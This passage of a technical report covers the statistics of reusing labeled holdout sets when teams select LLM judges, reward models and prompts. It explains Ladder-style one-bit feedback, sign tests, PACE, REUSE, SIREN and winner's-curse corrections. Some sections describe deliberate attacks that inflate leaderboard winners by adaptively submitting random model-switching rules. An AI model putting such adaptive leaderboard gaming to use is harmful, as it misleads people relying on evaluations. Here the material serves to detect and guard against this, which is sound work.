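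The team must fix T and K before the first query. If it picks the values that give the narrowest interval after looking at the history, the count is wrong. Information about the labels must also reach the candidates only through the bits. A language model that saw a public preference set during pretraining may have already learned some of the labels, and limiting the program's answers can't prevent that. Bertran and colleagues noted this risk in their own experiments and forbade pretrained models on ImageNet partly because of it.

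The bound limits how wrong a winner's score can be, but an "improved" answer is still weak evidence that a candidate is better. A second judge exactly as good as the first has almost a 50% chance of scoring higher. A few lucky candidates could use up most of a budget of seven improvements. Requiring candidates to win by a margin reduces this risk without changing the count of histories, because the answer is still one bit. The right margin depends on how many false promotions the team can tolerate, which the next section covers.

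Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout applies the same idea to scientific hypotheses. The program reports only whether a hypothesis passes a test on the holdout data, and the scientist stops after k passes. If each test would pass a false hypothesis with probability at most p, the chance of accepting any false hypothesis in s attempts is at most sᵏp. For a team that stops at the first pass, this is sp, the same as the Bonferroni bound for a list fixed in advance, because every earlier answer must have been "fail" and only one sequence of answers can precede each attempt. The ten-round example from earlier in this report allowed 1,023 possible candidates, but it would have allowed only ten if the team had stopped at its first success.

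### Agents that saw only one bit

To test whether less feedback leads to worse models, Bertran and colleagues repeated their agent experiment on all eight tasks, including the reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Some agents saw exact validation scores and others saw only the one-bit answers, with three runs of each per task. On every task, the one-bit agents did as well as or slightly better than the others on the holdout set.

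The researchers explain this by noting that an agent often chooses between quite different strategies, whose performance differs enough that it doesn't need exact scores. This is plausible early in a project, when a better optimizer or learning rate may bring a large gain. In late rounds of reward training, candidates may differ by half a point, and exact scores could be more useful for spotting a trend across several small changes. But on 1,000 pairs much of that apparent trend would be noise, so withholding exact scores may do little harm there too. In any case, three runs per task are too few to detect a modest disadvantage.

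For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues also calculated formal intervals, using 50 queries and seven improvements. They replaced the formula above with a tighter one for scores that are averages of right and wrong answers. It narrows the intervals most when accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, where the last model was about 94% accurate, it cut the half-width from 4.7 to 2.5 points. Across the five tasks, the half-widths ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout scores ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

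The reward model got no interval because it was scored by log-loss, which has no upper limit, and the bound requires a score between 0 and 1. A team could get around this by measuring how often the reward model prefers the same answer as the labeler. The tighter formula would help little, though, reducing the last half-width from 4.7 points to about 4.4 at 68% accuracy on 5,000 pairs.

With intervals this wide, a team can confirm only large gains. For their intervals not to overlap, the first and seventh winners would have to differ by about seven points on 5,000 pairs, or almost sixteen on 1,000 pairs. One-bit feedback can keep a team from badly misjudging its best candidate, but the team can't use it to confirm that a late round brought half a point of real improvement.

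### Separate scores for helpfulness, safety and style

So far, "best" has meant the highest score on a single measure. Developers usually want more detail, since a judge may do well on helpfulness and poorly on safety, and people may disagree about how much weight each should get. Allouah and Duchi show that this detail makes a holdout set harder to reuse, because a candidate that loses on one overall score may win under another weighting.

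The table adapts an example from their paper, with three judges submitted in order. The numbers are error rates, so lower is better, and they are extreme to make the pattern clear.

| Judge | Helpfulness errors | Safety errors | Equal weights | Safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

With equal weights, B sets a record and C does not, so a Ladder reveals nothing new about C. But C leads by 30 points on safety alone, and if users can also ask for the best judge on that measure, the program has to report that C wins. The program can't avoid this by checking only the weighting someone requests when C arrives, because a later user may request a different one.

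On a single score, each record leaves less room for improvement. With a margin of five points, a sequence can contain at most 21 candidates that each beat all earlier ones. Allouah and Duchi generalize this limit to frontier capacity, the length of the longest possible sequence in which each new candidate beats all earlier ones by the margin under at least one permitted weighting of the criteria. If there are five criteria and candidates are compared on only one at a time, the capacity is 101. If any weighting is permitted, capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

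More possible records allow more possible histories, so the team needs more labels. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of labels needed in the worst case still grows with log k, where k is the number of candidates submitted. But once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of labels needed grows with √k, as it does for a program that answers every query. Naming only the winner doesn't help, even if the team fixes the sequence of weightings in advance. An attacker can submit pairs of candidates for which the winner depends on one unknown quantity, then work out its value from which one wins.

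Allouah and Duchi's attack, described earlier, used random rules for switching between two language models. The table shows how much an attacker gains from the extra records on each benchmark. Single-score feedback revealed only new overall records, while Pareto feedback revealed all of a rule's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A false winner ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

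| Benchmark | Tasks | False winners, single score | False winners, Pareto | Rules revealed, single score | Rules revealed, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 56.0% | 93.2% | 2.2 | 1,018 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 76.0% | 88.4% | 2.3 | 529 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.01 | 12,964 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 61.2% | 100% | 1.8 | 1,787 |

The last two columns are averages over 250 trials and largely explain the false-winner rates. On HELM Lite, the random rules almost never beat the best real model overall, so the attacker learned almost nothing from single-score feedback. Pareto feedback revealed nearly 13,000 sets of task scores for the same rules. On the other three benchmarks, single-score feedback also produced many false winners, even though it revealed only about two rules per trial. Much of that inflation probably came from selecting the luckiest of thousands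 of rules, without combining any.

Requiring a minimum margin of improvement reduces false winners. On HELM Capabilities, Allouah and Duchi required each new result to beat all earlier ones by more than half a point, either overall or under some weighting of the tasks. The false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with a single score and 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins lowered the rate further but eventually hid real improvements, which made the published best scores less accurate.

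The attacks were deliberate, and nobody developing a judge would submit 32,768 random switching rules. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and check any resulting gains on new data. For now, the results are a good reason not to assume that the reassuring history of single-score leaderboards also applies to a dashboard with ten scores.

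### The Frontier Ladder and a simpler rule

Allouah and Duchi's remedy, the Frontier Ladder, keeps a set of noisy score profiles, each listing one candidate's scores on all criteria. When a new candidate arrives, the program finds the permitted weighting of the criteria under which that candidate most improves on the stored profiles. It compares that improvement with a threshold, adding noise to the comparison as Thresholdout does. If the candidate passes, the program adds noise to each of its scores and stores the new profile. It answers any request for a best score using only the stored profiles.

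The number of stored profiles can't exceed the frontier capacity, which limits how much the program reveals. With the constants in the proof, though, the program is far too noisy to use on a small labeled set. For two criteria, 5,000 pairs per criterion, 50 queries and a tolerated error of five points, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation at least 35 times the range of possible scores. Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler methods that use fewer resources could work at realistic sample sizes.

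A team with only a few criteria can instead decide in advance what counts as an improvement. For example, the program could report "improved" only if the average over all criteria rises and agreement on safety falls by no more than one point. This combines several scores into one bit, so the earlier count of histories still applies, provided the first version automatically becomes the record. If all 5,000 pairs have labels for all five criteria, covering five separate scores instead of one raises the final half-width only from 4.7 to 4.9 points. If each criterion has its own 1,000 pairs, the half-width is 10.9 points.

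The limit on improvements is essential. If the team instead accepted any candidate that was best on some criterion, it would receive more "improved" answers and reach its limit of seven sooner. The guarantee would still hold, but the search might end before the team found a good judge.

### Finding errors without opening the selection set

One-bit feedback doesn't show a judge developer why a change failed. Suppose the developer writes a new rubric that penalizes unsupported claims, and the program returns "not improved". The rubric may have fixed twenty factual errors and caused twenty others by penalizing ordinary opinions. It may have made no difference, or the judge may have started giving verdicts in a format that the scoring script can't read. Each problem needs a different fix, and the developer has to read individual cases to tell them apart.

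Bertran and colleagues' agents were less handicapped because they had training data. The reward-model agents could inspect 160,000 labeled pairs and run any calculation on them. Someone writing a prompt for an existing language model may have no training set, and so may be tempted to read the judge's errors on the only labeled pairs available.

The remedy is to set aside some labels as a development set that shares no prompts with the selection set the program protects. The developer can read every error on the development pairs, break scores down by criterion and revise the rubric as often as necessary without weakening the guarantee for the selection set. Nakkiran and Błasiok's proof likewise holds for any use of the exploration data, because those data are independent of the holdout.

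A team with 1,500 labeled pairs might use 500 for development and 1,000 for selection. The developer tries twenty rubrics on the 500 pairs, submits only the two or three most promising for selection, and learns one bit about each. Most bad ideas fail on the development pairs, which saves queries. Using all 1,500 pairs for selection would reduce the half-width after seven improvements from 10.5 points to 8.6, but the developer would have no errors to read. For a judge prompt, being able to read errors is usually worth the extra two points of half-width.

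Comparing results on the two sets can also reveal overfitting to the development pairs. If a rubric gains four points on those pairs but the selection program keeps returning "not improved", the developer has probably written rules for individual cases. The team should then label some new development pairs, which is safe to do at any time. Opening the selection pairs to find out what went wrong would make them useless for selection, because every later rubric could be written in response to them.

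## Deciding when a new judge or checkpoint replaces the old one

Teams often promote a new judge or reward model whenever it scores higher than the old one on the human-labeled set. If the two are equally good, this rule promotes the new one almost half the time. A paired test, which counts how often the new judge is right where the two disagree, lowers the risk of such a promotion to 5% for one comparison. With 2,000 labels and 200 disagreements, the new judge has to be right in about 113 of the disagreements. A team that reuses the labels for many rounds needs a stricter rule to keep the risk at 5% for the whole project. One such rule, REUSE, can require the new judge to be right in 133 by round five, and few late improvements are that large.

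### Keeping whatever scores higher

Suppose a new judge replaces the old one whenever it scores higher on 2,000 labeled pairs. If the two are equally good and give different verdicts on 200 of those pairs, the new judge scores higher 47% of the time, scores lower 47% of the time, and ties otherwise. If the new judge is truly one percentage point less accurate, it still replaces the old one about 7% of the time, or 13% with 1,000 pairs and 100 differing verdicts.

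Testing several candidates per round makes false promotions more likely. If the incumbent and four candidates are all equally good and equally similar to each other, each has a one in five chance of the top score. A team that promotes the top scorer will therefore replace the incumbent in about 80% of such rounds without improving on it.

Reusing the set slows the rate of false promotions, because a judge that won by luck leaves a high score for the next one to beat. Out of a hundred candidates as good as the first judge, about four will set a new record. The score on the set rises with each of these promotions, though none of the new judges is better. If the judge's verdicts vary from run to run and the team rescores the incumbent every round, the incumbent can lose its lucky score, which makes another false promotion more likely.

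### Counting wins and losses

A discordant pair is a labeled pair on which exactly one of the two judges agrees with the labeler. The candidate wins the pair if it agrees with the labeler. The test ignores pairs that both judges get right or both get wrong, because they give no evidence about which judge is better.

If the candidate has W wins among M discordant pairs and is no better than the incumbent, its chance of winning each one is at most one half. The chance of doing at least this well by luck is then at most

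p = Pr[Binomial(M, ½) ≥ W].

The team promotes the candidate if the exact sign test gives a p of 5% or less. McNemar's test, a common approximation, compares (W − L)/√M with a normal distribution, where L is the number of losses.

With 200 discordant pairs, 112 wins give p = 5.2% and 113 give p = 3.9%, so the candidate needs at least 113 wins to pass at the 5% level. Under McNemar's approximation, 112 would be enough. A result of 113 to 87 is a lead of 26 pairs, or 1.3 percentage points on 2,000 labels.

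Scoring both judges on the same pairs makes the comparison much more precise. If a team scored two judges, each with 68% accuracy, on separate samples of 2,000 pairs, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the team scored both on the same 2,000 pairs and the judges disagreed on 200 of them, the standard error would be 0.7 points.

The test still misses many real improvements. A candidate passes 86% of the time if it is truly two points better, 36% if it is one point better, and 14% if it is half a point better. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is no better than the current version.

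The 0.6-point gain that led the hypothetical team to a fourth round was a net difference of six pairs out of 1,000. If the blend and the round-two judge disagreed on 40 pairs, the blend matched the human label on 23 of them and the round-two judge on 17. If the two were equally accurate, the blend would do at least this well on those 40 pairs 21% of the time.

A total of wins and losses also doesn't show which verdicts changed. A judge that wins 113 to 87 gets 87 verdicts wrong that the incumbent got right, and a team may care a lot if those concern safety. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose two conditions for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. The new version must do sufficiently better on tasks the old one failed, and its average performance change on tasks the old one handled well must stay below a limit.

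That protection requires the candidate to show a larger gain, because the basic rule treats all of the permitted change as a possible loss. If the incumbent is right on 68% of pairs and the limit is 5 points on those pairs, the candidate must gain more than 0.68 × 5 = 3.4 points overall from the pairs the incumbent got wrong. Cai and colleagues also give a version that measures the losses directly, so candidates with smaller gains can pass.

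### Spreading the risk over many tests

If a team plans 40 comparisons and applies the Bonferroni correction described earlier, it runs each test at the 0.125% significance level, which raises the requirement from 113 wins to 122.

Teams rarely know in advance how many comparisons they will make. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the kth test at a significance level of 5%/[k(k + 1)], because these levels never add up to more than 5%, however many tests a team runs. The first test runs at 2.5%, the second at 0.83%, and the tenth at 0.045%. The method adapts the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, by replacing the proof with a statistical test on data drawn after the candidate is final.

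They tried it on an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they continued training with three learning rates, chose the best branch on a development set and tested it on 25,000 new random draws from a separate pool of images. The first candidate won 3,941 discordant cases and lost 954, so they promoted it. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development set but won 401 discordant cases and lost 405, so they kept the incumbent.

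The draws came from a fixed pool of about 50,000 images, so an image could appear in both tests. Drawing again is legitimate, but it shows only that the candidate is better on that pool. A team with 2,000 labeled pairs can't solve the reuse problem by resampling them, because the test would measure improvement only on those pairs. The result also applies only to the tested checkpoint. To show that a learning rate is better in general, a team would have to compare several training runs at each rate.

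Stricter tests also reject more real improvements. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 projects of 40 rounds in each of four settings. With a separate 5% limit for every test, 3.4% to 4.0% of projects had at least one false promotion, and a shared budget cut this to 0.2% or less. But the shared budget also lowered final performance in all four settings and used more data. Almost all the projects it protected had falsely promoted only changes with no effect, so it prevented very little harm. A team that restarts an expensive policy run after every promotion has more reason to avoid useless changes than one that can swap judges without a restart.

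### PACE: betting on each discordant pair

The sign test requires a team to fix the number of cases in advance. If the team checks after every hundred pairs and stops as soon as p falls below 5%, it has many chances to cross that threshold by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) solves this by treating the test as a series of bets.

The program starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the labeled cases in order. At each discordant pair, it bets half its wealth on the candidate, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. It promotes the candidate if the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the cases run out first. Eight straight wins from the start are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but each loss cancels nearly two wins.

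The threshold of 20 limits the risk of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent to 5%. With such a candidate, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so average wealth can't exceed its starting value of 1. If a gambler who stops at 20 got there more than one time in twenty, the average would be above 1. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the team checks the running total.

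The size of the bet affects which improvements the test can find. With bets of one half, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of discordant pairs. A judge that is two points better than the incumbent and disagrees with it on a tenth of all pairs wins only 60% of the discordant ones. With these bets, it would pass about 40% of the time within 200 discordant pairs, compared with 86% for the sign test. Bets of one fifth would raise its pass rate to about 75%. Wu and colleagues spread the starting wealth over several bet sizes, which is also valid if the team fixes the sizes beforehand.

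PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If a team tests 100 useless candidates on new labels, it should expect up to five false promotions. On reused labels, the guarantee can fail even for a single candidate, because the bets are fair only if the candidate doesn't depend on the labels. On a set of 1,000 pairs, the majority vote of 250 random labelings described earlier would disagree with a coin-flipping incumbent on about 500 pairs and be right on about 330 of them. PACE would almost certainly promote it, though it is no better than the incumbent on new pairs.

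ZayxShawn first presents the test as a remedy for repeated comparisons on one small development set, but then limits the formal claim to each candidate separately and treats reuse as an empirical question. The narrower claim is correct, because being able to stop at any time makes it valid to check one test repeatedly but doesn't address the separate problem of candidates that fit the sample.

The experiments used small Qwen2.5 language models to solve school math problems. A second model proposed changes to their instructions, and each rule reused the same 40 problems to decide which changes to promote. ZayxShawn then checked the promotions on 120 other problems. In one test, the starting instructions contained a deliberately harmful sentence, so removing it was a large, known improvement. Over five runs, the usual rule made 3.0 to 3.4 promotions per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false.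 PACE promoted the real improvement every time and nothing else. A paired test with a fixed number of cases did equally well.

In another test, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly. The usual rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, 72% to 100% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE and the other statistical rules each averaged less than one promotion per run.

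These results show clearly that keeping every change that raises the score can fill a system with useless changes. They provide little evidence about the small gains that matter late in reward training, because the planted improvement was worth 57 to 74 points. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points and the usual rule 18, though 17% of the usual rule's promotions were false. Each setting had only three to five runs, and 120 problems are too few to tell a one-point gain from no gain. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule, which saves computing time but no labeling costs for a team that already owns its labels.

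### REUSE: one error budget for every possible history

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for projects that test every round's candidates on the same labels. The program shows developers only which candidate it promoted, if any. Like one-bit feedback, this limits how many candidates the labels could have led to, so a correction can cover them all.

Suppose K candidates compete in each round, and p promotions have occurred before round t. The promotions could have fallen in (t − 1 choose p) different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. That makes (t − 1 choose p) × Kᵖ possible histories, each followed by K new comparisons. Every comparison gets an error budget of

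δ = α × w × v / [(t − 1 choose p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where α is the tolerated risk for the whole project, w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. These two weights divide α among the possible round numbers and promotion counts. For any one history, the labels had no influence on which judges the team compares, so an ordinary sign test is valid. The budgets for all comparisons that could ever arise add up to at most α. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the project is a real improvement.

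With four candidates per round and one promotion before round five, that promotion could have happened in any of four rounds and gone to any of four candidates. Each of these 16 histories leads to four comparisons at round five, or 64 in total. The weights are 1/30 and 1/6, so δ = 0.05/(30 × 6 × 64), or about 0.0000043. By default, the program uses half of δ for the sign test and the rest for a lower bound on the size of the gain. The sign test's level is then about one in 460,000, so a candidate needs 133 wins out of 200.

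| Rule | Wins needed out of 200 | Lead on 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever scores higher | 101 | 0.1 points |
| One sign test at 5% | 113 | 1.3 |
| Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons | 122 | 2.2 |
| REUSE, first query, one candidate | 119 | 1.9 |
| REUSE, round five after one promotion, one candidate per round | 129 | 2.9 |
| REUSE, round five after one promotion, four candidates per round | 133 | 3.3 |

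The Bonferroni threshold is lower than REUSE's at round five, but it assumes that the labels haven't shaped the candidates.

REUSE's guarantee requires the labeled set to be independent of the starting system, the development data and any randomness in the search. It also requires that, after the search starts, developers learn about the labels only through promotion decisions. Any other leak voids the guarantee, as it does for one-bit feedback.

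*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) applies the same idea to medical software, with one hypothesis for each history of yes-or-no answers. It also transfers the error budget from a successful test to later ones, which makes real improvements easier to detect. REUSE doesn't do this, so its thresholds could probably be somewhat lower.

Medical regulators worry about bio-creep, in which a series of updates each look acceptable but gradually make a product worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules without error guarantees, but that rules with guarantees controlled it and still approved most useful changes.

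However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees hold only while the data come from the same distribution. In reward training, the policy's answers change every round, so a judge that passes REUSE may still be worse than the old one on current answers.

### The smallest improvement a team can detect

Sun and colleagues estimate how large a true improvement must be for REUSE to detect it reliably as

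√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n),

where d is the share of pairs on which the two judges disagree and n is the number of labels. For the round-five example with four candidates, d is 0.1 and the result is 3.6 points on 2,000 labels, slightly above the exact test's threshold of 3.3. With 10,000 labels, it is 1.6 points.

The formula requires about 72,000 labels to detect a gain of 0.6 points at this stage. Even a single test at the 5% significance level needs about 7,500 labels to detect such a gain half the time.

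The threshold rises with each promotion because more histories become possible. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of tests, if the thresholds rise much more slowly than REUSE's, a deliberate search can eventually force a false promotion using only the promotion decisions. The proof uses graded scores and an artificial searcher, so it doesn't show that an ordinary team would cause a false promotion.

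### What happened in the Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared several promotion rules in the forest-cover (Covertype) experiment described earlier, in which a language model revised a classifier over 200 rounds. They applied the rules using 2,000 or 10,000 reused cases and measured every promotion on 50,000 cases that no rule had used. The table gives the average final improvement in points and the total promotions over 30 runs.

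| Rule | Final gain, 2,000 cases | False / all promotions | Final gain, 10,000 cases | False / all promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 7.04 | 75 / 390 | 7.19 | 71 / 426 |
| Separate 5% tests | 6.45 | 4 / 193 | 7.23 | 3 / 243 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 0 / 38 | 6.90 | 0 / 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 / 97 | 7.19 | 0 / 177 |

The separate tests are a fixed-sample version of PACE, and the Bonferroni rule divides 5% among all 1,600 possible comparisons.

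REUSE and Bonferroni both avoided false promotions, so the experiment provides no evidence that counting histories prevented errors Bonferroni would have allowed. With 2,000 cases, they differed in how much real improvement they accepted. The search procedure explains this difference better than REUSE's formula does.

REUSE screened drafts on 20,000 development cases before testing them on the reused set. In a separate set of runs with 2,000 reused cases, it tested on the reused set only about four times per run. With one draft per test, the fourth test after two promotions would use a significance level of 0.05/1,440, close to Bonferroni's 0.05/1,600. But a REUSE draft could combine several changes, while the Bonferroni method had to test much smaller edits one at a time.

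Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE without the draft procedure, which edited the incumbent directly and tested one candidate on the reused set every round. It made 30 promotions with 2,000 cases and 100 with 10,000, none of them false, but the simpler Bonferroni rule made 38 and 194. A Bonferroni rule that screened drafts and planned for only a few tests might have done as well as REUSE with drafts, but the researchers didn't try one.

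A reward-training team with 2,000 reusable labels is unlikely to have another 20,000 for screening. Sun and colleagues also tested a smaller development set of 500 cases, with a deliberately weak screen and 10,000 reused cases. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine useless candidates that reached it and made 47 promotions, none of them false. Promoting every submitted candidate without testing it led to six false promotions, though final performance was about the same.

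Unguarded selection also did nearly as well as REUSE in the main experiment. Taking the best of eight led to 75 false promotions with 2,000 cases, but most did little harm. The largest loss was 0.89 points, and later improvements more than made up for such losses. A team that only wants a good final judge, and can replace judges easily, may reasonably accept some false promotions, but it shouldn't treat each promotion as proof of progress.

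Strict testing did less harm here than it would late in reward training, because large improvements were available. With 2,000 cases, the smallest true gain that REUSE promoted was 1.2 points. Neither Sun and colleagues nor ZayxShawn tested their rules on a reward model or human preference labels.

### Noisy labels and graded scores

Random labeling mistakes don't invalidate the sign test, because an equally good candidate still wins half the discordant pairs. But they make real improvements harder to detect. If labelers pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, regardless of what either judge prefers, a true gain of two points shrinks to a measured gain of 1.2. A single test at the 5% level on 2,000 labels, again with 200 disagreements, would then detect it 47% of the time instead of 86%. REUSE's 3.3-point threshold would correspond to a true gain of 5.5 points.

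Extra votes on the same pairs reduce the noise, but labeling new pairs is more efficient if mistakes are independent and equally common on all pairs. One vote on each of 6,000 pairs detects the two-point gain more reliably than a majority of three votes on each of 2,000. None of these tests can detect a bias that the judge shares with the labelers.

If several pairs share a prompt, as in the earlier example of 400 prompts with five pairs each, the team should average the difference between the two judges' results across each prompt's pairs and treat the set as 400 graded observations.

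The sign test is unsuitable for graded scores because it ignores the size of each difference. A candidate that is slightly closer to the human grade on 120 answers and much further away on 80 would pass, even though its average error is larger. A betting test can account for size by scaling each gain or loss to the difference in score. If X is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, with scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues multiply wealth by 1 + λX, where λ is the share of wealth at stake. They warn against clipping large differences, because the test would then measure something other than the average improvement.

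For graded scores, REUSE calculates a lower confidence bound on the average difference and promotes a candidate only if the bound is above zero, or above a minimum useful gain the team set in advance. When scores are simply right or wrong, this test is less sensitive than the sign test. In the round-five example, a candidate would need a lead of about 4.7 points instead of 3.3. With finely graded scores, the bound is tighter if most differences between the two judges are small.

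## Reporting the winner's score and checking it with fresh labels

A promotion rule helps a team choose a judge, but the winner's score on the reused labels may still be too high to report. If the team finished all its candidates before scoring any of them, a statistical correction can remove most of the inflation. If the team used earlier scores to develop its candidates, it needs fresh labels to measure how well the winner agrees with people. But with 1,000 old pairs and 1,000 fresh ones, an audit with fresh labels detects an inflation of two points only about 41% of the time.

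### Two questions about a winner

Suppose a search for a better judge prompt ends with one that would agree with people on 72% of new pairs. If the team repeated the whole search twice with different labels, it might get prompts that agree on 69% and 66%. Judges chosen by this procedure would then have an average accuracy of about 69%. The 72% figure matters if the team is about to train a policy on this judge, and the average matters if it is comparing two search methods or deciding whether to pay for another search.

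A team may also want to know whether it picked the best candidate available. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, uses "regret" for the loss from failing to pick the best option. It separates regret from two forms of the winner's curse, in which the winner's measured result exceeds its true value. The best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker cares about.

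The first question is easy to answer with fresh labels. The team scores the chosen judge on them and reports the result. If the judge agrees with the labels on 72% of 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 2.8 points. The question is harder to answer if the team also wants to use those labels to choose among several finalists.

### How SIREN works

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for this situation. It has six steps when applied to judges.

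1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of judges.
2. Collect a separate pool of labeled pairs that the search never used.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. Score every judge on the first half and give higher-scoring judges more weight.
4. Score every judge on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random splits and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which randomly reweights the labeled pairs many times.

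If judge k scores S_k on the first half, its weight is exp(S_k/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all judges. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest-scoring judge. The table shows one split with invented scores.

| Judge | First half | Second half | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 69% | 33% | 11% |
| B | 72% | 71% | 34% | 84% |
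| C | 69% | 67% | 33% | 4% |
| Weighted average of second-half scores | | | 69.0% | 70.6% |

The main experiments used a temperature of 1. With scores between 0 and 1, this makes the weights nearly equal, so SIREN's estimate is close to the plain average of the shortlist. The estimate is the expected score of picking one judge at random, using the weights as probabilities. A team that intends to use judge B would get an estimate two points below B's second-half score, because the estimate also includes the other judges' scores.

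A lower temperature brings the rule closer to picking the leader, but the mathematical guarantee requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, 95% intervals contained the true value at least 93.7% of the time with smooth weights, but as little as 89.8% of the time with a rule that always picks the leader.

The bootstrap has to account for how each labeled pair changes the weights when it falls in the first half of a split and the scores when it falls in the second. SIREN adds up both effects for each pair over all ten splits, then multiplies the totals by 2,000 sets of random numbers to see how much the estimate varies. Leaving out the effect on the weights lowered the coverage of the 95% intervals to as low as 91.7% in one set of simulations.

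### What SIREN found on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models with random search and with DSPy, a program that optimizes prompts automatically. They used four search budgets, for a total of 176 comparisons.

They calculated a reference value for SIREN's weighted rule from 100,000 random splits of the same pool. On average, the highest score on the shortlist was 1.0 to 3.1 points above this reference, depending on the subject and search method. They also used the reference as the truth to check whether each method correctly indicated that tuning had beaten the default prompt. The highest score was correct in 109 of 176 comparisons and SIREN in 167.

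Most of the gap in these results comes from comparing the best prompt with something close to the shortlist's average, rather than from a winner's curse. When Zhang and colleagues measured each method against its own target, the highest score was only 0.22 points too high on average, and both methods then gave the correct verdict in 165 comparisons. The 0.22 is probably an underestimate, because this check treats the pool as the whole population, so a prompt's good luck on the pool is counted as quality.

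A simulation with equally good candidates avoids the problem, because every rule for choosing among them has the same true value. With 50 candidates and 500 cases, the highest score was 4.3 points too high. Its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value 49% of the time, while SIREN's interval contained it 94% of the time.

### Why splitting can't repair used labels

SIREN's pool must be separate from the labels used in the search. If a team reuses its old 1,000 pairs as the pool, the second half of each split is not a true holdout, because the search has already fitted the candidates to both halves. Splitting corrects only for the final choice among finished candidates. For example, the majority vote of 250 random labelings described earlier scores about 65% on the old pairs. It would also score about 65% on a random half of them, so SIREN would return the same inflated score.

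SIREN also doesn't fully answer the second question, about the average judge a procedure would produce, because its guarantee is conditional on one completed search. Answering that question directly requires repeating the search. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran ten searches on five development samples. The winners averaged 35.2% on separate questions, close to SIREN's estimate of 35.0% from a single search. But the 95% interval for the gap between the single search's weighted rule and the repeated winners ran from −3.0 to 1.9 points, so SIREN's estimate could be off by more than a point.

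A team with enough computing time can repeat an automated search, but it can't easily repeat one in which people read errors and rewrote the rubric, because those people now remember the errors.

### Correcting the score of a leaderboard winner

If the team has no separate pool but its list of candidates was fixed in advance, it can estimate the inflation from the old labels. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) develops such a correction for public leaderboards and includes it in a report called RULER, which also shows how uncertain each model's rank is.

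The method estimates how much selection inflated the winner's score by repeating the selection on random samples of tasks. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, it draws 268 at random, allowing repeats, and ranks the models again. It then subtracts the new winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. The estimated inflation is the average of this difference over 5,000 samples, multiplied by √(268/500) because luck affects scores more in smaller samples.

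The program draws fewer than 500 tasks because a model that leads by luck on the full set would carry that lead into every full-size draw. Smaller draws are noisier, so the lead matters less. The program also redraws whole tasks, which preserves any tendency of similar models to fail on the same ones. A team with 1,000 labeled pairs would draw 501 and multiply by 0.71. Unlike the earlier best-of-k formula, this method doesn't assume that all the candidates are equally good or equally similar, though its theoretical guarantee does assume exact ties within groups of models.

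On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the score of the two models tied for first among 173 from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

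Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark and scoring the selected models on the other half. The average error in the top score fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The method can overcorrect. In a simulation with two models ten points apart, it subtracted 0.18 points from the winner's score, although the true inflation was about 0.01 points.

Xu and colleagues warn that adaptive submissions can cause additional bias. The correction can then fail badly, as it does for the majority vote, which scores 11 points above the best of the 250 labelings that went into it. The vote wins nearly every random draw, so it gets almost no correction, even though all of its lead is inflation. A small correction is reassuring only if the team built its candidates without using the scores.

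### Auditing a used set with fresh labels

Most reward-training projects have used their labels adaptively, so the team has to compare the old set with new cases. An audit has five steps.

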